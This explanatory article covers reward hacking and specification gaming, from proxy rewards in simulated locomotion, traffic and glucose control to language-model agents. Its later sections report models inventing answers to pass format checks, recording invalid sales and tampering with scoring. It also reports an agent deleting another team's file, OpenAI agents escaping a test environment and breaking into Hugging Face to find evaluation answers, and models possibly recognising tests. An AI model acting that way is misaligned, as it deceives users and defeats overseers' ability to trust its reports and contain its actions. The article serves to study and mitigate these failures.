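In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted to distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. They point out that designers usually choose a measure that works within the range of behaviour they imagine. Their definition makes this range explicit as a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation, r, with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

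One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a learning algorithm controls a few of the cars. The true aim is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When all the cars drive much as humans do, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys. An agent trained on average speed stops its cars on the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone behind the stopped cars is stuck. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure could not be predicted from the original correlation.

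Suppose the three-policy character's base policy is walking, and distance and true value are correlated while it walks. If the character ends up crawling, that is reward hacking, because crawling has a true value of 2 and walking has a true value of 6. However, Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if a policy that is optimal under it does worse than the base policy. Running is optimal under distance, so distance is not hackable by their definition, although it is by that of Skalse and colleagues. Designers who read that a reward is "hackable" therefore need to check which definition the writer is using.

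### Staying near a trusted policy

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy:

maximise: proxy return − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. To calculate χ², the program squares the new policy's share of each state-action pair, divides by the base policy's share, adds up the results and subtracts 1. An action that the base policy rarely takes therefore incurs a large penalty if the new policy takes it often. If the correlation is perfect, λ is zero and there is no penalty.

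Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy return exceeds the base policy's by more than the penalty, the true return must also exceed the base policy's. The result depends on having the right value of r, but it doesn't require measuring the true return.

Suppose the character's choice of gait is a single action in each episode, and the base policy walks in 98 episodes out of 100, crawls in one and runs in one. The correlation between distance and true value is then 0.91, and λ is 0.57.

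| Policy | Distance | Penalty | Distance minus penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Always crawl | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Always run | 20.0 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 20.0 |

The penalty is the same for crawling and running, because the base policy does both equally rarely. It outweighs the gain from crawling, which is less than 2 metres, but not the gain from running, which is almost 14 metres.

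This result depends on the one episode in a hundred in which the base policy runs. If the base policy never runs, the calculation divides by zero, and the guarantee does not cover any policy that runs. A character that starts from a steady walk would be safe from crawling, but it could not progress to running or jumping under the guarantee and could at best walk faster. If the base policy sometimes crawls and never runs, the longer episodes have the lower true value, so the correlation is negative and distance does not qualify as a proxy. A designer who wants running would need a base policy that already runs some of the time, perhaps one trained on a recording.

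The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares actions or the states they lead to. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences commonly penalise changes in the model's choice of words, which are its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that comparing actions can fail when an episode has many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a slightly weaker push from one of a walking character's ankles is a small change in torque, but repeating it at every step may make the character fall. A penalty for a walking character should therefore compare postures and movements as well as torques.

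Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings. In the table, higher scores are better, and the "penalty" column uses their chi-squared measure on states and actions together.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
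| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

In every setting, optimising the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, while adding the penalty produced a better one. In traffic and glucose control, the penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11 per cent, perhaps because good policies there look very unlike the base policy. The chatbot has no figure in the last column because its "true" reward was a larger learned model, which the researchers found agents could also hack.

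These results use the best-performing penalty weight for each method, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess. The theoretical value of λ also depends on r, which cannot be computed exactly without the true reward. However, the penalty worked over a fairly wide range of weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since introduced another training method based on the same definition.

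### What a stronger optimiser does

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured what happens as agents become more capable without a trusted policy to limit how far optimisation can go. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

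| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the traffic simulation, agents with small networks merged and slowed the motorway slightly, while agents with large networks raised the average speed by never merging their own cars at all. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. It is hard to foresee because the true reward shows little sign of trouble as networks grow, then drops sharply at a certain size. Most of the proxies also had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so they were not obviously bad choices.

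Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they gave the pandemic agent better information by testing more of the population, its true reward fell slightly. In one version of Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

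They sort their proxies into three kinds, all of which have counterparts in locomotion. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights, as when the penalty for effort is too large. It can measure the wrong thing, such as distance instead of running. Or it can measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, like the foot-contact measurement that did not cover the moment when a six-legged robot flipped onto its back.

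Whether more capability helps depends on which policy the proxy ranks highest. In the three-policy example, distance ranks running highest. An agent that gets stuck at crawling has a true value of 2, and a stronger optimiser can fix this search failure by finding the run, which raises the value to 20. Now suppose that a penalty for effort makes crawling rank highest. This is a specification failure, and a stronger optimiser makes it worse. A weak optimiser that never gets beyond walking keeps a true value of 6, while a stronger one finds the crawl and lowers the value to 2.

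Riverraid provides an example of a harmless proxy. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive and for shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents instead found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

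Early in training, the designer cannot tell from the learning curve which fault is present. With or without the effort penalty, the score rises as the character goes from walking to crawling, while the true value falls from 6 to 2. The designer could identify the fault by using Ng's test with a competent runner.

Better optimisation can also reveal both a weak search and a flawed reward in the same simulated body. Skalse and colleagues describe an experiment with *Half Cheetah*, the flat two-legged runner, in which improved training produced a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. Earlier training had evidently not found the highest-scoring gait available, but a designer who wanted a faster run would have been no better off with the cartwheel.

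### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

Researchers distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward correctly describes the task but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with the task during training. "Goal" here means only the outcome that the policy reliably brings about.

A character might be rewarded for reaching a flag that always stands at the right-hand end of the track during training. Running to the flag and running to the right then earn the same return, so training doesn't favour one over the other. If the designer later moves the flag to the left, the character may still run to the right, upright and at full speed, and earn nothing.

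The written reward correctly gives the misdirected runner a low score in the new situation, whereas it gives the crawling figure a substantial reward, under the conditions in which it trained, for a gait the designer doesn't want. The remedies also differ. Rewriting the reward would not help the runner, because the reward was never wrong, but placing the flag at both ends during training probably would.

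The distinction is easy to blur because reward hacking can also involve unfamiliar situations. Once the cars stopped on the slip road, average speed was no longer a good sign of short journeys, so the agent was still successfully maximising the written reward but no longer serving the designer's aim. In the flag example, the agent's behaviour fails to match the designer's aim even though the reward still does.

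### Language-model agents that satisfy the test and not the task

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text, running commands and using other software. Developers train many such models with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and programs that pass tests. Passing tests is a proxy for being a correct program, just as distance travelled is a proxy for running or jumping.

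*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Three involve coding or working at a command line, and the others include customer service, sorting email and recording sales. In the data-entry setting, the file that should describe one of the tasks is empty, and the checking program tests only whether the answer is in the right format. The model can report the gap or invent an answer. In the sales setting, the genuine sales fall short of the model's quota, so it can reach the quota only by recording sales that do not count.

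All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Companies have since replaced these models, so the ranking now matters less than the experiments' evidence about causes.

The most useful comparison covers four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first to reason with reinforcement learning, as with DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The second model gamed the settings more often in all four pairs, with relative increases between 32 and 170 per cent. An increase of 170 per cent would raise a rate from 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in this kind of training.

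Greater ability may explain part of the increase. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them, much as an agent with a small network never discovered that it could block the slip road. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The models may have gamed faulty tasks during training and continued to do so afterwards, in which case the cause would be a proxy that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Or they may have learned from honest successes to do whatever passes the test. This would be goal misgeneralisation, since passing a sound test and solving the problem earn the same reward, just as reaching the flag and reaching the right-hand end of the track did. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not tell which explanation was correct.

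Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed the settings more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two changes to the instructions. In the three settings where the task was impossible to do properly, they told the model that it could skip the task or give up. This greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, but made little difference to the others or slightly increased it. This permission worked best in data entry, where the rate of gaming fell to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for every other model. They then told the models not to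 use the exploit that each setting allowed. Gaming became less frequent for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely done it before. It almost disappeared in the sales setting, but the instruction helped much less in the programming settings. The instruction would probably help even less outside an experiment, because users can forbid only the exploits they have thought of.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

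More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using.

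The tracker's front page shows results for only the newest models. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
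| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and models from a single company range from 8 to 63 per cent, so training capable agents doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. This is consistent with the findings of Pan and colleagues, who kept each faulty reward fixed while they made the agents more capable. Companies can change the rewards, the training tasks and much else between models. Combining these rates with those of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wouldn't establish a trend, because the two tests use different tasks and count different things.

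Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether each scenario is fair. A low average can also hide rare but serious cases. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

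### How far the comparison with crawling holds

A simulated figure that crawls and a language model that invents a missing answer both satisfy a measure that is easy to compute, but in a way that nobody wanted. Any forward movement earns the distance reward, and the checking program accepts any answer in the right format.

*Humanoid*'s policy receives only measurements of its own body, so the designer's intention that it should run can influence it only through the reward. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its instructions usually describe the task in words, so it can often represent what the user wants, including requirements the user has not stated.

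In the experiments, an instruction not to record invalid sales almost eliminated the practice, although nobody retrained the models or changed how the setting scored them. An instruction could not change a crawling policy, which takes no text as input. In one run of the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noted that an article was missing, so it had the information it needed to act properly. But after reading the checking program, it worked out in the same text that only the format was examined, and it made up a summary. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mention such facts more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models reason about them more or only write down more of their reasoning.

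Crawling therefore illustrates how a literal score can reinforce the wrong behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what a language model lacks when it games a test. Training gave the figure no information about the difference between a crawl and a run except the distance each one covered. A language model may represent the difference between intended and unintended behaviour well and still choose the higher score, so telling it more about the user's wishes will not always be enough, as in the programming settings, where explicit instructions helped least. Some of these cases may still be honest misunderstandings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that their settings may contain ambiguities, but in most of them at least one model had a low rate of gaming, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough.

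Language models are also harder to test, because they can sometimes recognise a test from its contents and behave differently. A locomotion policy moves the same way whether or not anyone is recording its torso height, because the recording does not affect anything it senses. In these experiments the language models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Measured rates of gaming may therefore be lower than the rates in ordinary use.
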